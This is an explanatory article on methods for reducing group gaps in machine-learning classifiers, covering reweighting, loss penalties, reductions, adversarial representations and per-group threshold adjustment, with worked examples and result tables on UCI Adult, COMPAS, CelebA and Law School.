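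These cut-offs may not close the gap, because the weights equalise the labels, while the gap depends on how many men and women have probabilities above their cut-offs. Reweighting also has no strength setting for users to adjust if they dislike the result. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) found that reweighting gave good accuracy for the size of the gap it left, but that this gap was often substantial.

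For learning algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the data, copying or removing records until each of the four categories has its expected size. Their "preferential" version copies and removes the records closest to the decision boundary, where they think discrimination is most likely to have affected the label. With a decision tree on UCI Adult, this version reduced the gap from 16.48 points to 3.32 and accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%.

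Another method, called "massaging", changes the labels themselves. It ranks people by their estimated probability of a high income, then changes the labels of the highest-ranked women from negative to positive and those of the lowest-ranked men from positive to negative, skipping anyone who already has the new label. By the method's formula, removing the whole gap between men and women in the UCI Adult labels takes about 2,100 changes for each sex, or 8.6% of all records in total.

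Massaging works better with classifiers that are sensitive to small changes in the data. Kamiran and Calders tested this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common label among the k most similar training records. As they raised k from 1 to 19, both accuracy and the gap rose. With k = 1 the classifier copies a changed label, but with k = 19 the other 18 records can outvote it.

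More recent methods learn the weights with a neural network. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, warn that weights learned for one network come with no guarantee for a different model trained on the same data. This undermines one of the main reasons to change the data, which is to let others train any classifier on it.

### Adding a penalty to the loss

Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which normally measures only prediction error. A penalty adds the gap:

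loss = prediction error + λ × gap

The strength setting λ (lambda) is the weight given to the gap relative to error. If λ is 0.5 and both terms are in percentage points, shrinking the gap by one point justifies up to half a point of extra error. Setting λ to 0 gives the baseline classifier.

Training a neural network requires a smoother substitute for the gap in this formula. At each step, the program calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The gap itself gives no direction because it changes only in jumps, when a score crosses the threshold. If a woman's score rises from 0.42 to 0.43, her prediction stays negative and the gap does not change.

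The simplest stand-in for the gap in positive prediction rates is the difference between the two groups' average scores, which responds to any small change in a score. But this difference can be zero when the gap is large. Suppose everyone in group A has a score of 0.55, while half of group B has 0.2 and the other half 0.9. Both averages are 0.55, but with a threshold of 0.5, everyone in group A gets a positive prediction and only half of group B does.

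Better stand-ins compare all the scores in the two groups. A recent example is the Cauchy-Schwarz regulariser, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, introduced. ("Regulariser" is another word for a penalty.) It starts from the similarity of two scores z and z′:

similarity = exp(−(z − z′)² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on σ. The penalty is then:

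CS = log(average similarity within A) + log(average similarity within B) − 2 log(average similarity between A and B)

If both groups have the same distribution of scores, the three averages are equal and the penalty is zero.

In an example with σ = 0.2, group A has scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and group B has scores of 0.4 and 0.2. The average similarity is 0.80 within each group, counting each score's similarity to itself, and 0.22 between the groups, so the penalty is 2.57. If every score moves 0.05 towards the other group, the penalty falls to 1.42, even though no score has crossed 0.5 and the gap in positive prediction rates is still 100 percentage points. The penalty can therefore guide training before any prediction changes.

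Liu and colleagues compared the penalty with a baseline network over ten runs on each dataset. They did not use Law School.

| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult, by sex | 85.63% → 83.31% | 16.52 → 2.42 | 8.43 → 2.27 |
| COMPAS, by race | 66.99% → 65.62% | 17.24 → 1.79 | 19.44 → 1.48 |
| CelebA, by sex | 78.14% → 65.05% | 51.66 → 0.98 | 35.67 → 1.53 |

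The results on UCI Adult are good. On COMPAS, the accuracy loss is about as large as the standard deviation between runs, so its size is uncertain.

On CelebA, the penalty used by Liu and colleagues lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points in their own results, although they write that their method reduces accuracy by less than 3.1% in every case except COMPAS by sex. Always predicting the more common label would be about 51% accurate, so the penalty removed about half of the network's advantage over a constant guess. The four other penalties they tested lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points. Some loss is expected when the base rates differ by about 40 points, but training also became less reliable, with the standard deviation of accuracy between runs rising from 0.47 to 3.80 points.

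Penalising one gap can widen another. When Liu and colleagues penalised only the difference in average scores on UCI Adult, the demographic parity gap between the sexes fell to 1.29 points, but the equal opportunity gap rose from 8.43 to 20.15 points. This is probably because far fewer women than men have a high income. A classifier that gives both sexes the same share of positive predictions therefore tends to identify a larger fraction of the high-earning women than of the high-earning men.

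The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty reduced both gaps in the table, so the difference between men and women must have moved to the false-positive rates, which neither gap measures. Suppose the classifier finds half of the high earners of each sex. These true positives are 15.6% of all men but 5.7% of all women. The overall shares of positive predictions can then be nearly equal only if a much larger share of women than of men get a positive prediction by mistake.

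The penalty's strength, λ, has to be chosen by trial and error because no formula predicts the gap that a given value will produce. On UCI Adult, raising λ for the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the demographic parity gap from 6.7 points to 2.8, but raising it to 0.1 widened the gap again. Adding another penalty can also widen a gap. When Liu and colleagues combined the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty with another standard measure of the distance between distributions, the equal opportunity gap rose from 2.27 points to 13.42.

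Liu and colleagues define their classifier with the sensitive attribute as an input, so it would need a person's group at decision time. The penalty uses group labels only to compare scores during training, so it does not itself require the group at decision time.

### Setting a limit on the gap

A lender who uses a penalty to get the gap below 5 points has to guess the penalty's weight λ, train a classifier, measure the gap and try again. Agarwal and colleagues' method lets the user set the limit, ε, directly. For demographic parity, each group's share of positive predictions may differ from the overall share by at most ε.

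*BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes that the gap between two groups can then be at most 2ε, since one group's share may be ε above the overall share and the other's ε below it. The gap can reach 2ε only if the groups are the same size. On UCI Adult, men are about two-thirds of the records, so the overall share is closer to the men's share and the gap can be at most about 1.5ε.

The method is called a reduction because it turns the problem into a series of ordinary training runs. It works like a game between a learner, which trains classifiers, and an auditor, which sets a penalty, called a multiplier, for exceeding each limit.

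1. The multipliers start out equal and cancel out, so the learner's first classifier is the baseline classifier.
2. The auditor measures how far this classifier exceeds each limit, and raises the multipliers most for the limits it exceeds by the most.
3. The program converts the multipliers into a cost for each possible prediction on each training record, and the learner trains a new classifier with the lowest total cost.
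4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until neither side could gain more than a small, preset amount by departing from its average choice so far.

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends Agarwal and colleagues' method from tasks with two possible labels to tasks with more than two.

For an example of step 3, suppose the multipliers add 0.10 to the cost of a positive prediction for a man on UCI Adult. The adjustments have to average zero over the whole dataset, so a positive prediction for a woman becomes 0.21 cheaper. An ordinary mistake still costs 1:

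| | Cost of a positive prediction | Cost of a negative prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man above $50,000 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Other man | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Woman above $50,000 | −0.21 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Other woman | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |

Only the difference between the two costs matters, and it becomes the record's weight. Each round is therefore ordinary training on reweighted data and can use any learning program that accepts weights. If the multipliers grow large enough, the lower-cost prediction for some records is the opposite of their label, and the program trains on that prediction instead.

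With these costs, the best cut-offs are 55% for men and 40% for women. They fit the earlier formula for the most accurate classifier with a given demographic parity gap, with t ≈ 0.07. The fixed weights of Kamiran and Calders give cut-offs of 58% and 28%, which do not fit the formula for any t. A reduction should therefore be able to reach the same gap as those weights with slightly fewer errors, at least if the classifier estimates the probabilities well.

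The final result is a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds, and the program picks one of them at random for each decision. A mixture is useful because there may be no single classifier whose gap exactly equals the limit. Suppose the limit is 2 points, and the learner can produce one classifier with 85% accuracy and a gap of 6 points and another with 83% accuracy and no gap. The first breaks the limit, and the second gives up more accuracy than necessary. Using the first for a random third of decisions and the second for the rest gives an average gap of 2 points and an accuracy of 83.7%.

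With the mixture, two identical applicants can get different answers, and a rejected applicant might succeed just by applying again, which is hard to justify to the person concerned. The mixture also takes up a lot of memory because the program has to keep every classifier. *FIFA* (2022) notes that this makes it less practical for large networks.

Agarwal and colleagues offer an alternative that produces a single classifier. It trains a classifier for each point in a grid of possible multipliers and keeps the one with the best trade-off. With two groups, the search covers one number for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it covers three and six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation.

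Training a large image network even a few dozen times can take a lot of computation. *FairALM* (2020) trains a single network, combining multipliers with a penalty and adjusting them during training. On CelebA, this reduced the gap with little change in precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct), and training was steadier than with a penalty alone.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that, with enough training records, the mixture comes close to meeting the limits on new data. The amount by which it may exceed them shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records behind each rate. Equalized odds on UCI Adult depends on the true-positive rate for women, which is calculated from only 1,669 high-income women, so its uncertainty is about five times that of a rate calculated from the whole dataset.

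Agarwal and colleagues tested their fairness-aware training method on UCI Adult, COMPAS, Law School and a Dutch census, using logistic regression and decision trees. It matched or beat reweighting, relabelling and threshold adjustment, within statistical uncertainty. Most methods greatly reduced the gap between groups without much effect on accuracy. To make the comparison fair, all the classifiers were given the sensitive attribute as a feature, although only threshold adjustment requires it at decision time.

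### Adversaries and fair representations

The early layers of a neural network turn a person's features into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the last layer turns the representation into a score. If the representation contained no information about the person's group, any classifier that used only the representation would have a demographic parity gap of zero.

Adversarial training tries to remove this information with a second network, the adversary, which guesses the person's group from the representation. Delobelle, Temple and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Adversaries*, write the loss as:

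L = E − λD

E is the main network's error in predicting the label, and D is the adversary's error in guessing the group. Each training step adjusts the adversary's parameters to lower D, and the early layers of the main network to lower E and raise D. Many programs do both at once with a "gradient reversal" layer, which flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the early layers. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the group.

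Training is unstable because the two networks have opposing objectives. Each time the early layers change, the adversary has to relearn how to predict the group, and each improvement in the adversary changes what information the early layers have to remove. If the adversary is too weak, its failure to predict the group is only weak evidence that the information is gone, since a better adversary might still find it.

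A subtler problem is that the early layers can raise D without removing any information about the group. If the two groups are equally large and the adversary has no information about which one a person belongs to, it can do no better than give each a probability of 50%, for a logarithmic error of 0.69. If it gives the correct group a probability of only 10%, its error is 2.30. The loss therefore favours a representation that makes the adversary wrong over one that gives it no information. But if the adversary picks the wrong group 90% of the time, reversing its answers gives the right group 90% of the time, so the representation still contains the information. The adversary will soon learn to reverse its answers, and the early layers then have to change again. Delobelle and colleagues raise the same objection, that the shared layers can end up explicitly encoding the sensitive attribute.

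Their remedy is to generate training examples that resemble real ones but a similar classifier misclassifies, and to alternate between retraining on these examples and training with the adversary. They report smaller gaps between groups and better predictions on several datasets. But their COMPAS experiment is hard to compare with others because the network learns to predict the COMPAS tool's risk score instead of re-arrest.

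Even a perfect adversary might remove too much information from the features. Sohn and colleagues prove that predictions can never depend on the group more strongly than the features they come from. Making all the features independent of the group is therefore a stricter requirement than making the predictions independent, and it can destroy useful, harmless information. On CelebA, a representation with no information about a person's sex would have to lose most of its information about hair, make-up and beards.

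*Learning to Ignore* (2021) trained fair representations on CelebA at several strength settings. The higher settings made the classifier fair but significantly reduced its accuracy. Giving the classifier the person's sex along with the representation helped it predict "attractive", but it then needed the sensitive attribute when making decisions as well as in training.

Some newer methods avoid training one network against an adversary. *FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to give similar representations to paired records. On UCI Adult, it pairs each high-earning man with a random high-earning woman, and everyone else with a person of the same sex and income class. This should make the representations of high-earning men and women similar. The method has no separate setting for the strength of the fairness objective, which makes it easier to use but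 gives the user less control over the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

Tayebi and colleagues also try to prove that the pairing suppresses information about sex, but their proof has a sign error. Its last step shows that training rewards such information and that opposite-sex pairs only reduce the reward. The experiments may still be sound, but this proof does not explain their results.

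### Why a closed gap can reopen on new data

All of these methods measure the gap, or a stand-in for it, on the training data. A network with enough parameters can memorise that data, and a small gap there may then be a poor guide to the gap on new data.

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, studied fairness-aware training on CelebA with MinDiff, a penalty in Google's TensorFlow software. Their networks predicted whether a person had blond hair, and the penalty was meant to give blond men and blond women the same true-positive rate. About 15% of CelebA images show blond people, and only 6% of those show men, so blond men appear in about 0.9% of the images. Baseline classifiers wrongly label blond men as not blond much more often than they do blond women.

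A network that has memorised all 162,770 CelebA training images labels every blond man and woman in them correctly. Both groups then have a true-positive rate of 100%, so the penalty on the gap between the rates is zero for any λ and no longer affects training. But the network may have memorised the particular blond men in those images without learning to recognise blond hair on men in general, and so may still miss a larger share of blond men than blond women in new images.

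Veldanda and colleagues varied the size of the network and found that MinDiff shrank the gap between groups in networks too small to memorise the training data, but had almost no effect in larger ones. They then adjusted the thresholds so that every network had a gap of at most 10 points. Under this limit, some small networks trained with MinDiff made fewer errors than large ones, even though large networks were more accurate without any fairness objective.

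The same argument applies to any gap that depends on errors, including the equalized odds gap and the accuracy gap. It also applies to reweighting, because a weight has no effect on a record the network already classifies correctly with near certainty. But even perfect predictions leave a demographic parity gap when the base rates differ, so a penalty on that gap continues to affect training. This does not guarantee a small gap on new data.

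A natural remedy is to keep the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Veldanda and colleagues tried stopping the training early, penalising large parameters, and a technique called flooding, which replaces the prediction error E with:

|E − b| + b

Flooding raises the training loss E whenever it falls below a chosen level b. The network therefore keeps making some mistakes on the training images, which leaves a gap between groups for the fairness penalty to reduce. All three remedies made the large networks fairer, and flooding worked best on CelebA. With a suitable remedy, large networks became fairer than small ones.

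*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that large networks also overfit to fairness objectives other than MinDiff in face recognition and medical diagnosis.

A shortage of group labels can have the same effect even when there are plenty of records. *FRAPPE* (2023) trained a network with MinDiff on all of the UCI Adult training records, but supplied the sensitive attribute for only 0.1% of them, a few dozen people. The gap in false-positive rates quickly vanished among those people but kept growing on the test set during training. With enough group labels, the gap was small on both the training and test sets.

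## Setting thresholds after training instead

Threshold adjustment can reduce a gap between groups without training a new classifier. It keeps the existing classifier's scores and changes only the cut-off each group must reach. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) worked out how to do this for equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Researchers have since used their method as a baseline for new ones.

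The method requires a sample of people with known scores, groups and labels. It does not require their features or access to the model's internals, so it also works on a classifier bought from another company. Once the lender has set the cut-offs, each decision requires only the applicant's score and group.

### Finding the cut-offs

1. Score a sample of people whose labels are known, preferably people the classifier did not see in training.
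2. For each group, calculate the true-positive and false-positive rates at every possible cut-off. These rates form the group's ROC curve.
3. Find the combinations of rates that meet the fairness requirement, and pick the one with the fewest errors.
4. Look up the cut-off that gives each group its chosen rates.

Equal opportunity is the easy case because each group can reach any true-positive rate by lowering its cut-off far enough. The program therefore searches only over the shared true-positive rate and gives each group one fixed cut-off.

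For equalized odds, there may be no pair of cut-offs that matches the false-positive rates too. Take the earlier lender again, with 300 applicants in group A and 100 in group B, and suppose that its scores are less informative about group B:

| Cut-off | Group A: TPR / FPR | Group B: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% / 5% | 40% / 5% |
| Loose | 80% / 20% | 65% / 20% |
| Very loose | 95% / 50% | 85% / 50% |

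At every false-positive rate in the table, the lender finds a smaller share of the good borrowers in group B than in group A. It can't raise group B's curve without better scores, so it has to lower group A's results to match. The most accurate shared result is 65% / 20%, which group B reaches with the loose cut-off.

The lender reaches it for group A by applying the strict cut-off to a random two-thirds of applicants and the very loose one to the rest. This gives a true-positive rate of ⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 95% = 65% and a false-positive rate of ⅔ × 5% + ⅓ × 50% = 20%. Applicants above the strict cut-off therefore always get a loan, those below the very loose one never do, and those in between have a one-in-three chance.

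Without a fairness requirement, the lender would use the loose cut-off for group A and the strict one for group B, with an overall accuracy of 81%. Requiring equalized odds lowers accuracy to 73.6%. The share of good borrowers who get a loan rises from 40% to 65% in group B and falls from 80% to 65% in group A. Hardt and colleagues write that the classifier has to treat everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict.

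Some classifiers give only a yes or a no. The lender can then close the gap only by overturning some answers at random, which loses much more accuracy. In the original lender's table, the classifier approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in group A, against 50% and 5% in group B. The best solution is to reject a random 32% of the people it approves in group A and approve a random 9% of those it rejects in group B. The lender then approves 54.5% of good borrowers and 13.6% of bad ones in both groups, and accuracy falls from 81.5% to 72.8%. With the scores, the lender could have used the loose cut-off for both groups and kept an accuracy of 80%. Chai and colleagues prove that this kind of random flipping is sub-optimal, but their proof does not cover moving the cut-offs.

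### What it cost in a credit-score example

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. Under this assumption, approving a borrower who defaults costs about 4.6 times as much as rejecting one who would have repaid.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
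|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds reduces profit more than twice as much as equal opportunity here because the scores predict default best for white borrowers, and equalized odds stops the lender from using that extra accuracy. The two kinds of error have very unequal costs, so these losses of profit don't measure losses of accuracy.

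### How close to the best possible result

Hardt and colleagues also proved that if the scores are the true probabilities, adjusting thresholds gives the best possible classifier with no equalized odds gap. No training method could do better. For imperfect scores they proved a weaker guarantee:

extra loss ≤ 2√2 × d

Among people in the same group with the same label, the proportion whose model score is above a cut-off can differ from the proportion whose true probability is above it. The largest such difference, over all groups, labels and cut-offs, is d. If d is one percentage point, the adjusted classifier's error rate is at most 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best possible classifier.

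The guarantee is too loose to settle which method is better in practice, so experiments are needed. Liu and colleagues' penalty reduced accuracy by only 2.3 points on UCI Adult and 1.4 on COMPAS, so a method could meet the guarantee and still be clearly worse than its competitors.

### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Many papers report that their training method beats threshold adjustment. Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors confound these comparisons.

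If a paper builds its fairness method on a strong model but adjusts the thresholds of a weak one, the fairness method may perform better only because the strong model's scores are better.

The methods also leave gaps of different sizes. Researchers usually adjust thresholds until the gap is exactly zero, because simple software exists for this, while most training methods leave a gap of a few points. Removing those last few points tends to reduce accuracy the most, so the comparison makes threshold adjustment look worse than it is.

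To fix the second error, Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that adjusts thresholds for any chosen maximum gap r between groups. It picks a pair of rates for each group, on or below that group's ROC curve, to maximise accuracy while keeping any two groups within r of each other on both rates. Allowing some gap can also remove the need for randomisation, which one of their examples required at a zero gap but not at a gap of 5 points.

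Their remedy for the first error is "unprocessing", which is roughly threshold adjustment in reverse. It takes a classifier trained to be fair and sets each group's cut-off to maximize accuracy, ignoring the gap between groups. The resulting accuracy shows how good the underlying scores are.

Suppose that model A comes from ordinary training and model B from a fairness method, with these invented results:

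| Classifier | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 20 points |
| A, adjusted to no gap | 81% | 0 |
| B | 83% | 6 points |
| B, unprocessed | 84% | 18 points |
| A, adjusted to B's gap | 83.5% | 6 points |

B is less accurate but fairer than A, and more accurate but less fair than the adjusted version of A. None of the three beats another on both measures, so these comparisons don't show whether adjusting A's thresholds could match B's compromise. Unprocessing B allows a direct comparison, because A and the unprocessed B are both optimized only for accuracy. A is one point more accurate, which suggests that its scores are better. Adjusting A to a gap of 6 points instead of zero then gives a classifier that beats B.

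Better scores do not guarantee that A will be more accurate at every gap. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that artificial counterexamples exist, and their experiments test whether such cases occur in real data.

### The test on 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt used four ordinary models: logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. They combined these with five fairness methods. Two methods change the training data to hide the group, two are versions of Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, and one builds fairness limits into gradient boosting. Some methods work only with certain models, so there were 16 combinations, or 20 counting the four models without a fairness method.

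They trained 50 versions of each with randomly chosen settings, or 1,000 models per test. Ten of the eleven tests used the 2018 American Community Survey, a large census survey. These tests covered five prediction tasks, such as income and employment, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and ran each task once with four racial groups and once with two. The eleventh test used a medical-expenditure survey of 49,075 people to predict who would make heavy use of medical services.

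In each test, they unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the one with the highest validation accuracy regardless of its gap, and adjusted its thresholds to produce a range of gaps. On the test set, this model matched or beat the accuracy of all the others at every gap size, within 95% confidence intervals. Adjusting thresholds was also much faster. It usually took a few seconds once the scores were available, while the two reductions took ten to a hundred times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting.

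The experiments also suggest why. On the income task, the unprocessed versions of models from the best fairness methods had about the same accuracy and gap as ordinary models. Fairness-aware training had therefore barely changed the quality of the scores and had mostly moved people across the cut-off, which threshold adjustment does directly.

Fairness-aware training can still be useful. With four groups, the most accurate model on three of the five census tasks was trained with a fairness method, and Cruz and Hardt unprocessed it before adjusting its thresholds. They suggest that some fairness methods may produce better scores because they use more computing power. Their advice is better read as starting with the most accurate scores, whatever training produced them.

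Several of the eleven tests were also easy. With only two racial groups, the most accurate model had a gap below 10 points on four of the five census tasks, and below 1 point on two of them. It is hard to show that one method is better than another when there is almost no gap to close. The tests with four groups are more convincing. On the income task, for example, the gap was 38 points with four groups and 16 with two.

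Moritz Hardt is an author of both the original method and this study, but the code and the results for every model are public.

The study covers only equalized odds. It used only tabular data, so it provides no direct evidence about CelebA, which consists of images. The income task is a larger, newer version of UCI Adult, so the result very likely applies to UCI Adult too. It is less certain to apply to COMPAS, which Cruz and Hardt left out because of biased measurements and features that leak the label. COMPAS also has only about 6,000 usable records, and their smallest dataset, the medical survey, had wide confidence intervals with eight times as many.

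### Does it work for images?

Gradient boosting gives scores close to the true probabilities on many tabular datasets. Image networks may not, and their features may contain information about sex that thresholds can't remove. Two methods from 2026, both applied to CelebA, combine some retraining with a separate threshold for each group.

Chai and colleagues retrain only the end of the network. They freeze the layers that turn a photograph into features, and reduce those features to two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The new last layer makes a positive prediction when

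w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b ≥ 0

The weights w₁ and w₂ are the same for everybody, but each group has its own bias term b. If b is −0.2 for women and 0.3 for men, a woman needs a weighted sum of at least 0.2 and a man needs at least −0.3, so the bias terms act as group thresholds. Training sets the weights and both bias terms together to maximise accuracy minus λ times the gap.

Because there are only two features, Chai and colleagues can approximate the positive cases in each group with one two-dimensional bell curve and the negative cases with another, then calculate the error rates from those curves. The gap in error rates between groups then changes smoothly as the weights change, so training can reduce it directly.

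If the weights stay at their original values, this method is the same as ordinary threshold adjustment. Its best solution is therefore at least as good as adjusting thresholds alone on the data used to fit it, though it may be worse on new data. On CelebA, it left a smaller equalized odds gap than a method that only adjusts thresholds, but its advantage in accuracy was smaller than the variation between runs.

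Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, retrain more of the network. They want features that reduce the accuracy lost when thresholds are adjusted later, so that a company can change the permitted gap between groups at any time without retraining.

Their method starts from the "fairest" cut-offs, which leave no demographic parity gap. As the company permits a larger gap, the cut-offs move back towards one half and some predictions change. Each prediction that changes back removes the |2η − 1| expected errors that the fairest cut-offs had added, where η is again the person's probability of a positive label. Sakata and Fukuchi prove that

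accuracy at a given gap = accuracy at no gap + average of |2η − 1|

where the average counts zero for everyone whose prediction does not change. People close to the fairest cut-off add the most and are the first to change back. The early layers therefore learn to move scores towards that cut-off if they lie between it and one half, while the last layers learn only to predict the label.

This formula does not guarantee a better classifier. Suppose a group's cut-off is 0.60 when the gap is zero. A person with η = 0.55 then gets a negative prediction, which is right 45% of the time. Relaxing the limit on the gap changes the prediction to positive, which is right 55% of the time. For a person with η = 0.59, the figures are 41% and 59%. The gain in accuracy rises from 10 points to 18, but half of that increase comes from lower accuracy when the gap is zero. Whether the method improves the whole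 trade-off curve depends on how well it works in practice.

Sakata and Fukuchi tested it on CelebA ("attractive", by sex), UCI Adult (by sex), COMPAS (white defendants and everyone else) and UTKFace, a set of over 20,000 face photographs, where the task was to tell whether a person is at least 30. They measured only the demographic parity gap. Each method produced ten classifiers with different trade-offs, and they summarised these with the hypervolume, the area between the trade-off curve and a reference point with low accuracy and a large gap. A larger area is better. These are averages over five runs:

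| Method | CelebA | UTKFace | UCI Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds only (FairBayes) | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.785 | 0.760 |
| Sakata and Fukuchi | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.801 | 0.816 |
| Retrained for each trade-off (EPO) | 0.773 | 0.846 | 0.724 | 0.819 |
| Retrained for each trade-off (FairBiNN) | 0.692 | 0.888 | 0.755 | 0.841 |
| One network with an adjustable setting (YOTO) | 0.607 | 0.748 | 0.649 | 0.644 |

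On UCI Adult, thresholds alone beat all three older training methods, which agrees with Cruz and Hardt. Sakata and Fukuchi's method added very little.

On CelebA, by contrast, Sakata and Fukuchi's method beat thresholds alone by 0.094, and the advantage was similar in most of the runs, so the features clearly mattered. EPO, one of the older training methods, also beat thresholds alone on this measure. But it did much worse on a second measure, which penalises poor classifiers anywhere among the ten. EPO scored 0.456, compared with 0.262 for thresholds alone and 0.227 for Sakata and Fukuchi's method (lower is better).

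The COMPAS results are too noisy to support a ranking. The average advantage over thresholds alone was 0.057, but the median was 0.002, so a few runs account for almost all of it.

The CelebA result does not quite contradict Cruz and Hardt. Sakata and Fukuchi's method also ends with threshold adjustment, and its network may produce better scores. Sakata and Fukuchi did not unprocess the competing networks, so differences between the underlying models could explain part of the ranking. The result does show that adjusting the thresholds of an ordinary image network can leave room for improvement, at least for demographic parity.

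Simply combining the two methods does not seem to be enough to outperform both. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tests training a model with a fairness objective until the gap is fairly small and then adjusting its outputs. On two tabular datasets, the results usually fell between those of the two methods used alone. Sakata and Fukuchi may have done better because they trained the features specifically for the later adjustment.

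### The objection to separate cut-offs

The main objection to threshold adjustment is that two people with the same score can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. The scores of ordinary classifiers are often roughly calibrated within each group, meaning that about 60% of the people with a score of 0.60 have a positive label, whichever group they are in. Cruz and Hardt show that the best cut-off for such scores is the same in every group:

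best cut-off = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

When false positives and false negatives are equally bad, this cut-off is one half. Using different cut-offs for two groups means accepting some people while rejecting others who are more likely to have a positive label. In the earlier UCI Adult example, the cut-offs are 0.57 for men and 0.35 for women, so a man with a 50% chance of a high income gets a negative prediction while a woman with a 40% chance gets a positive one.

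Hardt and colleagues reply that uncertain predictions will hurt somebody. With a single cut-off, they hurt good borrowers in the group that the lender predicts badly, who can do nothing about it. With equal error rates, the lender loses money until it collects better data, which gives it a reason to do so. This argument is sensible when the lender can improve its data and weaker when it can't, yet they recommend adjusting thresholds only after better features and more data are no longer an option.

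Hardt and colleagues also show that it may be impossible to tell from the data whether separate cut-offs correct a bias in the scores or give one group preference. They constructed an example of two lenders with exactly the same statistics for scores, groups and outcomes. The first lender's scores combine financial history with the language an applicant speaks at home, which indicates the applicant's group but gives no further information about repayment. Separate cut-offs here would undo a kind of profiling. The second lender scores people only by their wealth, which determines how likely they are to repay and differs between groups. For this lender, separate cut-offs would favour poorer applicants from one group over richer ones from another.

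The objection also applies to fairness-aware training. Reweighting, for example, can have much the same effect as separate cut-offs, though the different treatment is harder to see.

The practical objection is that threshold adjustment, unlike most training methods, requires knowing each applicant's group at decision time. *CAFP* (2026) proposes avoiding this by averaging two model outputs for each person, presumably one for each value of the sensitive attribute. If so, averaging can remove only the model's direct use of that attribute. Deleting the sex column from UCI Adult hardly changed the gap, so averaging probably wouldn't change it much either.

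The law often restricts separate cut-offs too. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. According to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, a federal lending rule published in April 2026 ends liability for disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more, and restricts credit programmes that target customers by race or sex. Its effective date was July 21, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not agree with the agency's reading of the law. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data about ethnic origin unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The AI Act allows some use of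 such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, but it is doubtful that this covers using every applicant's ethnicity to choose a cut-off.

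## What closing the gap costs on each dataset

On all four datasets, researchers have removed most of a gap between groups while losing less than three points of accuracy, although some methods reduced accuracy far more. Chai and colleagues provide the best comparison because they tested several methods on COMPAS, UCI Adult and CelebA with the same networks and measures. Their own method, which retrains the last layer with a separate bias term for each group, left the smallest gap in most tests. In the others, its gap was within 0.3 points of the smallest.

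Their study leaves out Law School. Langenberg, Ma and colleagues tested reweighting on that dataset with logistic regression in *Formal Group Fairness and Accuracy in Automated Decision Making* (2023). Jung, Yu and colleagues trained networks on a different CelebA attribute, blond hair, in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2024). The table combines the three studies.

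| Dataset | Gap measured | Gap (points) | Accuracy | Points lost | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | Equalized odds (sum) | 38.89 → 1.04 | 65.58% → 63.91% | 1.67 | 13% |
| COMPAS, by race | Demographic parity | 22.89 → 1.31 | 65.58% → 64.24% | 1.34 | 11% |
| UCI Adult, by sex | Equalized odds (sum) | 20.72 → 3.11 | 85.16% → 83.47% | 1.69 | 17% |
| UCI Adult, by sex | Demographic parity | 17.67 → 3.03 | 85.16% → 83.64% | 1.52 | 15% |
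| Law School, by race | Demographic parity | 6.1 → 0.5 | 95.2% → 95.0% | 0.2 | about half |
| CelebA "attractive", by sex | Equalized odds (sum) | 26.42 → 3.04 | 82.67% → 81.53% | 1.14 | 4% |
| CelebA "attractive", by sex | Demographic parity | 18.62 → 2.93 | 82.67% → 81.17% | 1.50 | 5% |
| CelebA "blond hair", by sex | Equalized odds (larger) | 47.10 → 13.23 | 95.53% → 93.08% | 2.45 | 23% |

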